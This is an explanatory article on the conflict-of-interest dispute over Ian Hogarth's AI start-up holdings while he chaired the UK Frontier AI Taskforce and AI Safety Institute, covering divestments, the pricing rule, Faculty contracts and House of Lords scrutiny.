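# Ian Hogarth's AI investments and the conflict-of-interest dispute over the UK Frontier AI Taskforce

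## The appointment and the investments that raised the question

Ian Hogarth is a British technology entrepreneur and investor. In June 2023 the UK government made him chair of its new taskforce on the safety of advanced AI. He had been investing in AI start-ups for almost a decade, and he held stakes in Anthropic, the American company behind the chatbot Claude, and in three other companies whose business overlapped with the taskforce's work. On the day it announced his appointment, the government disclosed that he had agreed to give up such personal holdings but did not name the companies. Over the following months, journalists, campaigners and a House of Lords committee asked how the government was managing his interests.

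Critics have made three complaints about the episode, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that Hogarth had a conflict of interest, because his shareholdings could influence how he carried out his public duty, whether or not they did. The second is regulatory capture, in which public policy comes to favour the companies it ought to govern. This could happen even under a chair who owned no shares. The third, from other critics, is that one school of thought, the people who worry most about catastrophic risks from AI, had come to dominate British policy, which is a complaint about ideas and recruitment more than money.

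### Hogarth's career and how a venture investor makes money

Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge, where he built an early computer vision system to classify images of cancer biopsies. He then co-founded Songkick, a service that helps music fans find concerts, and ran it as chief executive. Warner Music bought it in 2017, according to *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023), a Reuters story in The Financial Express. He also wrote the annual State of AI report, a long slide deck on the year's research, business and politics, with Nathan Benaich, another investor. They wrote it together from 2018 to 2022, and Benaich has been sole author since, according to the report's website. Hogarth says on his personal site that he has invested in more than 50 start-ups that apply machine learning since 2014, in fields from drug discovery to defence, including Anthropic. He is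 also a partner in Plural, a venture capital firm that backs young European companies.

A venture investor buys a small part of a company while it is young and cheap. The shares seldom pay any income, so the investor makes money only by selling them later for more, to another investor, a larger company or the public on a stock exchange. Most of these investments fail and a few make up for the losses, so a small early stake in one very successful company can be worth more than everything else an investor owns.

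An investor's personal interest depends largely on whose money is invested. An angel investor uses personal money and keeps the whole gain. A fund pools money from outside investors, and its partners usually take a yearly fee and a share of the profit, often about a fifth. If a £100,000 stake grows tenfold, an angel gains £900,000. If a fund held the same stake, its partners would divide about £180,000 between them, and only if the fund as a whole did well. An angel who takes public office can also sell the stake, but a partner cannot sell the fund's shares to resolve a personal conflict, because the shares belong to the fund and its outside investors have a claim on the proceeds.

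Some reports blurred this distinction. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, attributed his 50-odd AI investments to Plural, and ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?* attributed more than 40 start-up investments to the firm. But his own count starts in 2014, and in October 2021 his author biography in the State of AI Report (2021) still described him as an angel investor in over 100 start-ups, without mentioning Plural. The firm appears in his biography a year later. Many of the investments were therefore probably his own.

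### The Taskforce and why a stake mattered

The government announced the taskforce in outline on 29 March 2023. On 24 April it committed an initial £100 million and used the name Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is an AI system that is trained on very large data sets and can be adapted to many tasks. At that stage the aims were largely industrial. Ministers wanted to develop Britain's own capability faster and encourage the adoption of safe models. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that the focus had moved during 2023 from balancing innovation against risk to a primary concern with safety.

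The UK government announced Hogarth's appointment in the middle of that shift, in a press notice of 18 June titled *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Ministers gave him direct access to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and to the Technology Secretary. They modelled Hogarth's taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines under another venture capitalist, Kate Bingham, and promised the new body the same "agility and delegated authority". The new taskforce was to carry out safety research before an international summit that autumn and to inform shared safety standards. AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models for this research. Sunak named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, UKTN (2023) reported.

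On 7 September ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. They told Parliament that the new name acknowledged "its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". In November it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), still within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, as Fortune (2025) reported. Hogarth remained chair throughout.

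A stake in an AI company became more awkward as the job turned into testing such companies' models. The UK government's first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), argued that "a neutral third party" had to develop the tests, since otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". A chair who owned part of Anthropic could hardly claim to be neutral about it. He could also expect to learn about unreleased models from its direct competitors, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Test results might affect a developer's valuation in its next funding round, and start-ups selling safety tools might hope to receive some of the Taskforce's budget.

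A friendly chair could have helped a company only in limited ways. The Taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), had no power to license or ban a model. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT wrote that AISI was "not a regulator", would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model and would not certify any system as safe. A chair would have had to favour a company through information, contracts, reputation or advice to ministers, which are less direct than a licence and harder for an outsider to observe.

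### The four holdings

DSIT used the phrase "in scope" for a company whose business related directly to the work of the Taskforce or AISI. In its register, the UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, it placed four of his investments in that category:

- Anthropic develops the Claude family of models. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, with a stated emphasis on safety.
- Conjecture is a London start-up under Connor Leahy that set out to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. Its founders expected human-level AI within about five years and thought it would be catastrophic on the current course.
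- Lakera is a Swiss company that sells software to protect AI applications from attack, for instance from prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its instructions.
- Stability AI, also from London, is best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. It releases many of its models openly, so that other people can download and modify them.

The department did not give the size or purchase date of any of the four stakes. Only the Anthropic stake has an approximate date. Benaich and Hogarth declared, on a slide about conflicts of interest in the State of AI Report of 12 October 2021, that Hogarth was an investor in Anthropic, ClipDrop, Faculty AI and LabGenius. He had therefore invested in Anthropic during its first year, long before ChatGPT made such companies famous. There is no public record of how much he invested or what the stake was worth by June 2023.

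In the State of AI Report (2022), Hogarth declared angel investments in two companies that the report mentioned, Anthropic and the defence company Helsing. The report also gave a full page to Conjecture, which it described as the first well-funded start-up devoted purely to alignment, and included Stability AI's fundraising in a chart, but his declaration lists neither company. This was not necessarily an omission. He may have invested after October 2022, or the money may have come from Plural, whose stakes would not appear in a list of angel investments. Plural's page on Conjecture names Hogarth as the investor but does not make clear whose money it was, although DSIT later described the Conjecture shares as his.

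The four companies did not all want the same things from government. On 12 September 2023 Hogarth gave evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee alongside witnesses including Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records Brooks welcoming a wave of "grass-roots innovation" built on openly released models. Hogarth called the choice between open and closed models "very nuanced". He expected the number of models on the scale of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable, to rise from one to about ten by the middle of 2024, and he wanted to know "how safe that proliferation is". A government finding that open release was dangerous would have hurt Stability AI, and might have helped a closed developer such as Anthropic. Someone with money in both had opposing financial interests, so it is hard to predict which policy a bias would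 have favoured.

### What Hogarth had argued, and what he had disclosed

In April 2023, about ten days before the government put £100 million into the Taskforce, Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race towards what he called "God-like AI". He meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), specifically a superintelligent computer that could learn and develop by itself and transform the world around it. He wrote that such a system "could be a force beyond our control or understanding" and might make the human race obsolete or destroy it. He acknowledged that no such system existed yet and that experts' estimates of when one would arrive ranged from a decade to half a century or more.

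His complaint was political as much as technical. In *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, a report on the essay for the news site Futurism, Noor Al-Sibai quoted his anger that decisions affecting everyone lay with "a small group of private companies without democratic oversight". He argued that the companies were running towards a finish line without knowing what lay beyond it. Longreads (2023) summarised him as wanting them to cooperate, spend more on alignment and accept some government oversight. In a passage that Longreads reprinted, he also acknowledged that AI was already harming particular groups of people, as well as posing a danger that "could rapidly affect all life on Earth". He thought the race would go on until a catastrophe woke up governments and the public.

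Hogarth told readers that he was "part of this community" and had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups. Al-Sibai reported the number but did not name the companies. The two State of AI declarations listed Anthropic. Hogarth also planned to keep investing, in start-ups that would pursue AI more responsibly.

An investor who wanted government to leave his companies alone would hardly have begun by demanding oversight of them in a national newspaper, as Hogarth did in the essay. Yet official concern about catastrophic risk could be expected to raise demand for what Conjecture and Lakera offered, and perhaps to favour Anthropic, which presented itself as the careful developer. Plural justified its investment in Conjecture by saying that alignment "will likely become a key feature of advanced AI systems". The 2022 State of AI Report, which Hogarth co-wrote, predicted that dedicated alignment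 organisations would attract more than $100 million within a year. None of this shows that he held his views for profit, and there is little reason to doubt his sincerity. But his sincerity could not settle the conflict-of-interest question, because sincere beliefs and a financial interest can favour the same policies.

### What the press reported in 2023

The House of Lords committee cited two articles from September 2023 as signs of public interest in Hogarth's work and his position on AI policy. Politico published "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans" on 14 September, and The Telegraph followed on 23 September with a piece on the experts helping Sunak to "seal his legacy". For the investments, the committee relied on Hogarth's website and an entry for Conjecture in Crunchbase, a database of start-up funding.

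Reports of the appointment in June had treated his investing mainly as a qualification. IBTimes UK's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to oversee AI research*, from 19 June, described him as a renowned investor and mentioned neither stakes nor divestment. ITPro's profile covered his start-up investments without raising a conflict of interest. Tech Monitor reported in a subheading that he would divest his AI interests, but it changed the terms slightly. It said he had agreed that, before taking over, he would divest from any company building foundation models or safety tools. The UK government had mentioned only "personal holdings", which excluded Plural's stakes, and had promised that mitigations would apply from the start of his role. DSIT's register gives both 12 and 14 June as his start date, so by either date he was already in post when the news came out on 18 June.

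Tech Monitor reported that Hogarth had stakes and would give them up. It did not accuse him of using the post to benefit them, a far more serious charge that would require evidence such as a decision, contract or leak. The House of Lords committee, which questioned him in public and DSIT's most senior civil servant in private, wrote that there was "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy.

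The tone sharpened in October, as the summit approached. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, complained in a pamphlet on "cronyism" that the people in charge of British AI policy were too "cosy with Big Tech". This is a complaint about regulatory capture, and its validity does not depend on what shares Hogarth owned. The pamphlet also quoted the government's June statement on Hogarth's interests, which it misdated to 18 October. On 30 October Byline Times (2023) came nearer to an allegation about money when it wrote that questions remained over "whether public money is being funnelled towards private benefit". After quoting the government's assurance about Hogarth's interests, it asked "What about the rest of the group?", which made this a question about the Taskforce as a whole.

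## How the conflicts of interest were defined and managed

When the UK government announced Hogarth's appointment, it promised to address any "actual, potential or perceived" interests that might conflict with his public duties. British officials define each of these terms separately, and how they classify a conflict affects what they must do about it.

### Actual, potential and perceived conflicts

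The UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*, in place since June 2022, defines an actual conflict of interest as a risk that an official's judgement "is or could be impaired or influenced by an extant secondary interest". This definition does not require proof that a decision went wrong. Hogarth met it on his first day as chair because he owned shares in Anthropic while leading a body that was preparing to test AI companies' models. AISI later tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

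A potential conflict is an interest that could impair an official's judgement in the future. One example is Hogarth's seat on the board of Unitary, which uses AI to detect harmful images and videos online. DSIT did not place Unitary in scope, but AISI's work could move closer to the company's business.

A perceived conflict exists where a reasonable person could think that an interest had influenced an official, even if it had not. Hogarth kept his shares in Stability AI on terms that prevent him from profiting from them. In September 2023 the company's head of public policy told a Lords committee that Stability AI particularly welcomed Hogarth's appointment, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Even with those terms, a listener who knew about the shares could reasonably have wondered whether they were connected to the company's welcome.

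Under the civil service guidance, officials must remove an actual conflict, for instance by divesting, recusing themselves or changing roles. They can leave a potential or perceived conflict in place if they mitigate it effectively. In June 2023 the government referred only to managing Hogarth's "potential conflicts", although his Anthropic shares met its own definition of an actual one. The wording made little difference to those shares, because he agreed to sell them, but it matters more for the interests he kept.

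Other official bodies classify conflicts differently. *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024), a guide from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, treats actual and perceived conflicts alike because officials must declare and mitigate both. It counts a conflict as managed only if a reasonable person would say that the official's work was objective and accountable. UK government guidance on the Procurement Act, by contrast, uses "perceived" only when a reasonable person would wrongly believe that a conflict existed.

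For Hogarth's own duties, DSIT cited the Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019), written for non-executive board members. They must avoid any clash between their private interests and their public role, including one that "could reasonably be perceived to arise". The Code also assumes that some members will have conflicts, since it expects new members to take the appointing department's advice on managing them and to agree the arrangements with the public body. Without that provision, the instruction to avoid conflicts might have ruled Hogarth out. Members must publicly declare relevant interests, including those of close family, and withdraw from discussing or deciding any matter in which they have a financial interest.

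### The agreement with the Permanent Secretary

Hogarth settled his terms with Sarah Munby, then DSIT's Permanent Secretary, the senior civil servant who ran the department. In a letter to the Lords committee, Munby (2023) wrote that they had gone through his direct and indirect holdings in detail and signed a joint statement, which she withheld as commercially sensitive. The measure for each holding depended on what the company did and how he held the shares. The UK government's register of his interests sets out three principal requirements:

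- Hogarth would hold no investments related directly to the work of the Taskforce or AISI.
- He would recuse himself from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest.
- He would not share non-public information that he gained as chair with outside interests.

Recusal works well for a contract, because someone else can choose the supplier, but it is poorly suited to setting the general direction of a small organisation. A chair who left every discussion of Anthropic's models would have missed much of the Taskforce's business, so divestment was the only practical remedy for holdings in companies like Anthropic.

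The register gives these outcomes for the five holdings that it names:

| Company | DSIT's ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In scope | Divested |
| Conjecture | In scope | Divested |
| Lakera | In scope | Divested |
| Stability AI | In scope | Shares kept, with no personal financial gain allowed |
| Faculty | Out of scope | Divested anyway |

Hogarth kept his Stability AI shares despite the requirement that he hold no such investments. DSIT did not explain why, or how the arrangement works. He may have been unable to sell freely, since shareholders in private companies often need the consent of the company or of other investors. The arrangement might, for example, be a promise to give any proceeds to charity. It appears harsher than a sale, because it denies him even the profit he had made before June 2023. But it separates him less completely from the company, since he remains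 a shareholder and may still have votes or a right to company information.

The published recusal requirement covers only procurement, while the Code covers every discussion or decision in which a member has a financial interest. This difference mattered most between Hogarth's appointment and the sales of his shares. In October 2023, four months after he started, Munby wrote that she and Hogarth were still "putting in place" the measures for each holding. DSIT has not published the dates of the sales or said whether he stood aside from discussions of the companies before the sales. The government's best answer to this concern is the way it priced the shares.

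### The June 2023 pricing rule

A private company's shares have no daily market price, and finding a buyer can take months. If Hogarth had sold at the price on the day of sale, he would have had a reason to want Anthropic's value to rise while he ran the Taskforce. DSIT and Hogarth therefore agreed to price the sales as at June 2023, when he became chair, so that he would not benefit financially from later events.

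If a stake was worth £100 in June 2023 and £400 on the date of sale, Hogarth would receive £100 from the buyer, who would gain the other £300 of value. If he had originally paid £10 for the stake, he would still make £90, all from growth before his appointment.

If the parties fixed the price at the outset, as the register implies, the rule worked much like an immediate sale, because Hogarth could no longer profit from a rise in Anthropic's value even while the shares were in his name. He could still lose money if the value fell. Had the hypothetical stake fallen to £40, nobody would willingly have paid £100 for it, so until he completed the sale he had some interest in the company not collapsing. If a buyer did pay the full £100, the rule would have protected him from a loss. DSIT removed that protection in a later agreement with Matt Clifford, another investor and adviser, by making the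 starting price a maximum, according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*.

The sums may have been large. Clark reported in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* that the venture firm Spark Capital was leading an investment in Anthropic in early 2023. In May, Anthropic announced that it had raised $450 million in a round led by Spark, but did not give a valuation. At a $4.1 billion valuation, a hypothetical 0.1% holding would have been worth $4.1 million when Hogarth became chair. If the share price had quadrupled by the time he sold, the pricing rule would have cost him $12.3 million. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual amount. DSIT did not publish the date of the sale, and in its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request about two other appointees, it treated the value of a person's shareholdings as exempt personal data.

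DSIT did not name the buyers either. This matters because a buyer could acquire valuable shares at an old price under this rule, so Hogarth could have passed a large benefit to a friend or business partner without keeping any of it. There is no evidence that he did, but a department checking the sales would have had good reason to ask.

Hogarth also kept any gain made before June 2023 on the shares he sold, including during the investment rush after ChatGPT's release. There seems little reason for even a stricter department to have taken that gain, since he made it before he had any public power over the companies. His acquaintance with their founders is harder to deal with, because selling shares cannot undo it and it was part of the reason ministers wanted him. The government's announcement praised his "connections across the AI sector".

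The published terms do not ban Hogarth from buying into the same companies after he leaves office. Munby told the committee that the standard business appointment rules would apply when Hogarth's term ended. The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* describes these as a way to protect the integrity of government while letting people move to outside jobs, so they focus more on new employment than on new investments. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that the government had scrapped DSIT by August 2026, which leaves another department to follow up any remaining obligations.

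### Faculty's contracts

Faculty, a London company that builds AI systems for businesses and public bodies, is the best test of DSIT's scope rule because DSIT ruled it out of scope even though the company did safety research for the Taskforce and then for AISI. Hogarth had declared an investment in the company in 2021.

DSIT concluded the first contract, worth £487,325, on 5 September 2023, twelve weeks after Hogarth started. According to Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services*, an official procurement notice, DSIT held no competition, on the ground that for technical reasons only Faculty could supply the services. The work ran until 3 November, the day after the Bletchley Park summit ended, according to Contracts Finder (2023). Government Transformation's *Frontier AI Taskforce creates safety research team* publicly named Faculty as one of three new partners, whose work would include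 research into the risks around existing safeguards.

In January 2024 Faculty received a larger contract, which Contracts Finder (2024) lists as a direct award of £1,054,475 for three months' research on subjects including spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim) and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). In October 2024 Faculty won a third contract, worth £298,630, to help AISI's safeguards team by mapping how attackers might abuse selected closed models and what protections those models had (Contracts Finder, 2024). The three awards total about £1.84 million.

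None of this shows that Hogarth helped Faculty. The agreement required him to stand aside from the award if he still owned shares on 5 September 2023. If he had already sold them, he no longer had a financial conflict. DSIT has not published the sale date or any record of a recusal, so outsiders cannot tell which applied. In either case, the pricing rule should have prevented him from profiting if it covered the Faculty sale, as the register suggests.

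The contracts show the weakness of a test based on a company's main line of business. In June 2023 the government gave "companies building foundation models or foundation model safety tools" as its example of holdings that Hogarth would sell. A consultancy such as Faculty can fall outside that description and still receive more than £1 million in contracts from the Taskforce's successor. Hogarth was wise to sell his stake in Faculty voluntarily.

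### Plural

Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, with DSIT's agreement, and continued his normal duties there. Because he could not sell the fund's shares himself, the agreement relied on recusal. Under the published terms, he was to take no part in decisions to buy or sell Plural's investments in companies directly in scope. If Plural had invested in Conjecture, for instance, his sale of his own shares did not affect the fund's stake, and his partners would have to decide what to do with it.

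The next part of the sentence in the register is less clear. DSIT wrote that Hogarth would also recuse himself from "any direct economic interest in such companies", except where he counts as a minority passive investor in a collective investment vehicle. This could mean that he gives up his share of Plural's profit on in-scope companies, or only that he takes no decisions about his own interests. On the second reading, he could stay out of every meeting about a company and still receive part of the gain when the fund sold it.

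The exception is reasonable because a passive minority investor owns a small part of a pooled fund without choosing what it buys. Someone with a pension might own a small stake in an AI company this way without knowing it. Hogarth is hardly a passive investor in Plural, which he helps run as a general partner, so the exception presumably concerns other people's funds. DSIT set no size limit in his published terms, whereas Clifford's later agreement restricted changes to fund holdings once his interest in any one company exceeded about £2,500.

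Hogarth's access to official information is harder to manage. He promised not to share what he learned as chair, but he will still know it when he considers investing through Plural in an AI start-up that DSIT regards as out of scope. He might know, for example, which capabilities AISI expected to see within a year, or which safeguards kept failing. The Code partly addresses this by forbidding board members to misuse official information for personal gain, but that rule would be difficult to enforce because an investor can nearly always give another reason for backing a promising company.

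### Directorships and the change of remit in 2025

Hogarth's register lists directorships at Unitary, Proxima Fusion, Oriole Networks, Hadash, a Plural management company, and Phasecraft, which he chairs. None of these is among the four companies DSIT named as directly in scope. DSIT also considered investments made by his spouse, who runs the carbon removal start-up Supercritical, not to be directly in scope.

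The ruling is easy to accept for most of the directorships. Proxima works on nuclear fusion and Phasecraft on software for quantum computers. Oriole, which develops optical networks for AI data centres, comes closer to a conflict because its customers' demand depends partly on how fast companies build larger models, and Unitary comes closer still. A director also has legal duties to the company, so any conflict would remain even if Hogarth owned no shares.

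In June 2023 DSIT could fairly say that software for moderating online content was not a safety tool for foundation models. That argument weakened in February 2025, when the government renamed AISI. SC Media UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security* listed fraud and child sexual abuse among the AI-enabled crimes the institute would work on, alongside cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. A company that detects harmful images might well sell to customers worried about some of those crimes.

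Whether the remit changed is debatable. Fortune reported Hogarth's insistence that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security", which would imply that the old scope test still fitted. The AI Security Institute later described a shift to a "clearer, more focused remit". A narrower remit would not necessarily bring new companies into scope, but a new emphasis on particular crimes could.

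DSIT updated the register on 24 February 2025, two weeks after the change of name, but did not publish a new test. The UK government gave Hogarth's reappointment as the reason for the update. The list of in-scope companies stayed the same, and the test still referred to the AI Safety Institute. Munby had promised "regular checks and controls" as the work developed. Officials may have reviewed Unitary again and reached the same conclusion, but the register does not say whether they did.

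The AISI chair's sale of his Anthropic shares proved worthwhile when the institute was renamed. The government announced at the same time that it had recruited Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services (Coulter, 2025, *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand*). If the chair had still owned the shares, he would have had to explain them again.

### The case for accepting such conflicts, and for a stricter rule

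The main argument for Hogarth's appointment was that the government badly lacked people who understood frontier AI. He told the Lords committee that DSIT had one researcher with a machine learning background when he arrived, and that the people he wanted to hire could earn ten times as much in the private sector. A ban on anyone with AI investments would have excluded many of the people best able to recruit them. Ministers also wanted a chair in place before a summit less than five months away.

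Hogarth took the job unpaid and described selling his shares as "reasonably expensive". That counts in his favour, especially if Anthropic's share price rose steeply before the sale, but financial sacrifice is weak evidence of neutrality. The lack of a salary also made one problem worse, because someone in an unpaid government job normally has to earn a living elsewhere, and Hogarth did so at a firm that invests in technology start-ups.

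A complete ban on conflicting interests would not have matched normal British practice either. The National Audit Office calls conflicts a normal part of business in any organisation. Transparency International UK explains that ministers may either give up an interest or stand aside from the matter it affects. DSIT's Sovereign AI unit, defending a later appointment, described the same combination of recusal and agreement with the Permanent Secretary as standard practice.

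However, the National Audit Office found in November 2024 that civil service bodies were applying their systems for managing conflicts inconsistently. In guidelines for its member governments, the OECD warns that badly managed conflicts can weaken citizens' trust in public institutions. An arrangement may lose that trust even if everyone follows it. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that in September 2026, five days after joining Anthropic, Clifford announced that he would step down as chair of ARIA, a public research agency, although a department had approved his recusals.

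A stricter rule could have required Hogarth to sell every in-scope holding before he started, but the pricing rule achieved most of that without the delay. The case for a stricter rule is stronger for Plural. The government could have paid him a salary and asked him to stop making AI investments there while he was chair. He might have refused, and the Taskforce would then have lost him shortly before the summit. By the end of 2023 the summit was over, and the department could have asked him each time it renewed his term.

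## What Parliament and the public were told

The Lords committee ended up broadly satisfied with how DSIT had managed Hogarth's interests but dissatisfied with how little it had told the public. A department can manage a conflict of interest properly without disclosing how, or disclose it without managing it. If Hogarth had sold every in-scope share in July 2023 and DSIT had not disclosed the sale, he would no longer have had a financial interest in those companies, but an OpenAI employee about to give the Taskforce access to an unreleased model would have had no way of knowing that. DSIT could also have published a full list of his shares and done nothing about them.

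The government named no companies in its June 2023 press notice. A diligent reader could still have identified two of the four companies in scope, Anthropic from Hogarth's own declarations and Conjecture from Crunchbase, but could not have found out whether he had sold his shares in them.

### The hearing of 12 September 2023

Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the Lords committee, thanked Hogarth for taking on a public role and said that conflicts were inevitable when someone came into such a job from industry. She called this "a perfectly reasonable issue that just needs to be managed" and asked him how DSIT was managing it.

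Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee that his investments had been his greatest worry about accepting the post. He said that he and Munby had reviewed each one, and that there was "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares for an unpaid job. He did not name the companies, and nobody on the committee asked him to.

Stowell had asked specifically about "the business that is still investing in new technologies", presumably Plural. Hogarth talked only about investments he had already made, and she did not press him. The public did not learn until a year later that he had agreed to recuse himself from some of the firm's decisions.

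She told him that disclosing as much as possible was in his own interest. She said that if DSIT had not published the steps it had taken, she might write to the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, to suggest it. Hogarth welcomed the idea, but said that the companies were commercial organisations and that how they were handling his divestments was "a reason for waiting until it is all done". At least some of the sales were therefore probably unfinished three months after he had started. He added that he and Munby had tried to be "whiter than white" and that he welcomed any scrutiny.

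### The letters of autumn 2023

Stowell wrote to DSIT on 22 September to ask for more information. Munby replied on 19 October, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. She withheld the signed joint statement on commercial grounds but offered a summary to reassure the committee. She said the Taskforce followed the same conflict-of-interest procedures as the rest of the department.

In her summary, Munby wrote only of "measures" and "mitigations" and did not mention divestment, which the government had already made public. Ministers had announced in June that Hogarth would divest from certain kinds of company, and he had told the peers in September that he was doing so.

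She did offer to meet Stowell to discuss the details. The committee questioned her in private, and Stowell wrote to the department again on 30 November. By then the Taskforce had become AISI, which Donelan (2023) called "a more permanent structure" in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. That weakened the case for waiting, because a few months of secrecy before a summit might be tolerable, but secrecy was harder to justify in a lasting institution under the same chair.

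### The Lords report and the government's replies

In its February 2024 report, the committee wrote that the private explanations had reassured it, and it saw no suggestion that Hogarth's investments were linked to policy. But it found that the government had given the public too little information and recommended a public statement within six months of such appointments. For Hogarth, that would have meant a statement by mid-December 2023.

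The committee's reassurance deserves some weight because its members had no obvious reason to protect DSIT and criticised the government's AI strategy at length in the same report. But they relied on the department's account of what Hogarth had declared, and there is no sign that they examined the sale agreements. Their recommendation was also modest, since a department can confirm that someone has sold shares without disclosing the price or the buyer.

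In a three-sentence passage on conflicts of interest in the government's response of 17 April, Donelan (2024) agreed that it was important to guard against them. She wrote that everyone who joined AISI's Research Unit had to declare any conflicts, which the department then handled under a process agreed by the Permanent Secretary. Staff made these declarations to their employer. In that passage, she did not mention the chair or say whether she accepted the proposal for a public statement.

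Computer Weekly reported that the response and Stowell's answer to it came out on the same day. In that answer, dated 2 May, Stowell (2024) wrote that the committee was disappointed that ministers had not publicly committed to stronger safeguards, which needed to go "beyond declaring interests". Her concerns now extended beyond Hogarth's shares to regulatory capture and the government's growing reliance on outside experts. She warned that even an unfounded perception of closeness between officials and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust. She did not mention Hogarth or repeat the request for a statement within six months, which made it easier for the government to reply in general terms.

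Donelan (2024) did so on 16 May. She wrote that the government had brought technical experts into its own ranks "without compromising our impartiality" and that AISI would not determine regulation. She did not promise to publish the chair's interests, though AISI's limited powers were not a reason to keep them private. Six days later Sunak called a general election, which Labour won in July.

### The register and the case for earlier disclosure

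On 14 October 2024, under the new government, DSIT (2024) published a collection of registers of interests for people it had appointed. It added Hogarth's on 18 October, sixteen months after his appointment was announced. The government had now named the four in-scope companies and confirmed that he had sold his shares in three of them. His first term ended less than eight weeks later, on 11 December 2024, according to the UK government.

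The committee's pressure may have helped get Hogarth's register published, but DSIT also published registers for members of its boards and committees, so his could have been part of a wider exercise. Stowell wrote to Munby again on 29 October, eleven days after the register appeared. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Munby* (2024) the next day and closed its work on the inquiry three weeks later.

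Commercial confidentiality was a reasonable ground for keeping some details private during the sales. Shareholders in private companies often sign agreements that limit what they can reveal. A buyer who knows someone has to sell can hold out for a lower price. People might also have misread a sale by the government's safety chair as a judgement on the company.

These are good reasons to withhold prices, buyers and contract terms, but weaker reasons to withhold the names of companies. The government had already announced that Hogarth would sell, so anyone he approached with Anthropic shares could have guessed that he had to. The need for confidentiality during a sale also does not justify much delay in disclosing it afterwards. Without the sale dates, outsiders cannot tell how long DSIT waited. The register was prompt if the last sale closed in September 2024, but DSIT took more than nine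 months to disclose the sales if Hogarth had completed them by the end of 2023.

The best argument for earlier disclosure is that the public knew least before Hogarth sold his shares, when a conflict of interest is most serious. DSIT agreed its first contract with Faculty a week before he gave evidence to the Lords committee. With a list of his holdings, the peers could have asked whether he still owned shares in Faculty and whether he had stood aside from the decision to award the contract.

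DSIT could have named the in-scope companies in June 2023, announced that Hogarth would stand aside from specific decisions about them until he sold his stakes, and later confirmed each sale without giving a price. This might have weakened his bargaining position a little, but it would have spared him some of the suspicion, as Stowell told him at the hearing.

### Hogarth's later terms as chair

Hogarth's register appears not to have been kept up to date. It lists a second term from 12 December 2024 to 9 December 2025, divided in two by the institute's change of name, and in January 2026 the UK government still showed it as last updated in February 2025. He seems to have stayed on after that term, since the AI Security Institute's *About* page still named him as chair in June 2026, three years after he started. There appears to be no public notice of a further term.

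The missing dates matter because DSIT tied some of the safeguards to Hogarth's time in office. It wrote that he would continue his duties at Plural "during his appointment as chair" and recuse himself from certain decisions there. Someone reading the register in 2026 could not tell whether he still had to recuse himself. The business appointment rules also depend on the dates, because they apply only once his term ends.

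It is unclear whether Hogarth was still chair by the autumn of 2026. UKTN reported in August that Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, had become its director. In September the government appointed Jade Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, as vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), did not name the chair.

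DSIT classed Hogarth's post as a direct ministerial appointment, a category it describes as usually short-term and advisory. A chair who serves for three years or more hardly fits that description. Such a chair needs a register of interests that is updated at each renewal, whereas a short-term adviser may well have left before a slow disclosure process is complete.

### Whether practice changed

Matt Clifford is a technology investor who advised both Sunak and his Labour successor, Keir Starmer, on AI. In 2024 a member of the public asked DSIT for full copies of the declarations that Clifford and another investor, Saul Klein, had made to the department. Both men had government roles and owned shares in Faculty. Until then, the department had said only that they had declared all relevant conflicts to the Permanent Secretary. DSIT later improved on this by publishing a register for Clifford,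 with tighter rules on sale prices and fund holdings than Hogarth's.

Even so, the register was incomplete. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that Clifford had sat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, an investment firm focused on AI, while he was writing the government's AI action plan. DSIT had never listed the role. When the newsletter asked why, the department said he had left, although the firm's website still named him. Hakluyt Capital then said he had stepped down the previous week, as the newsletter was starting to ask questions.

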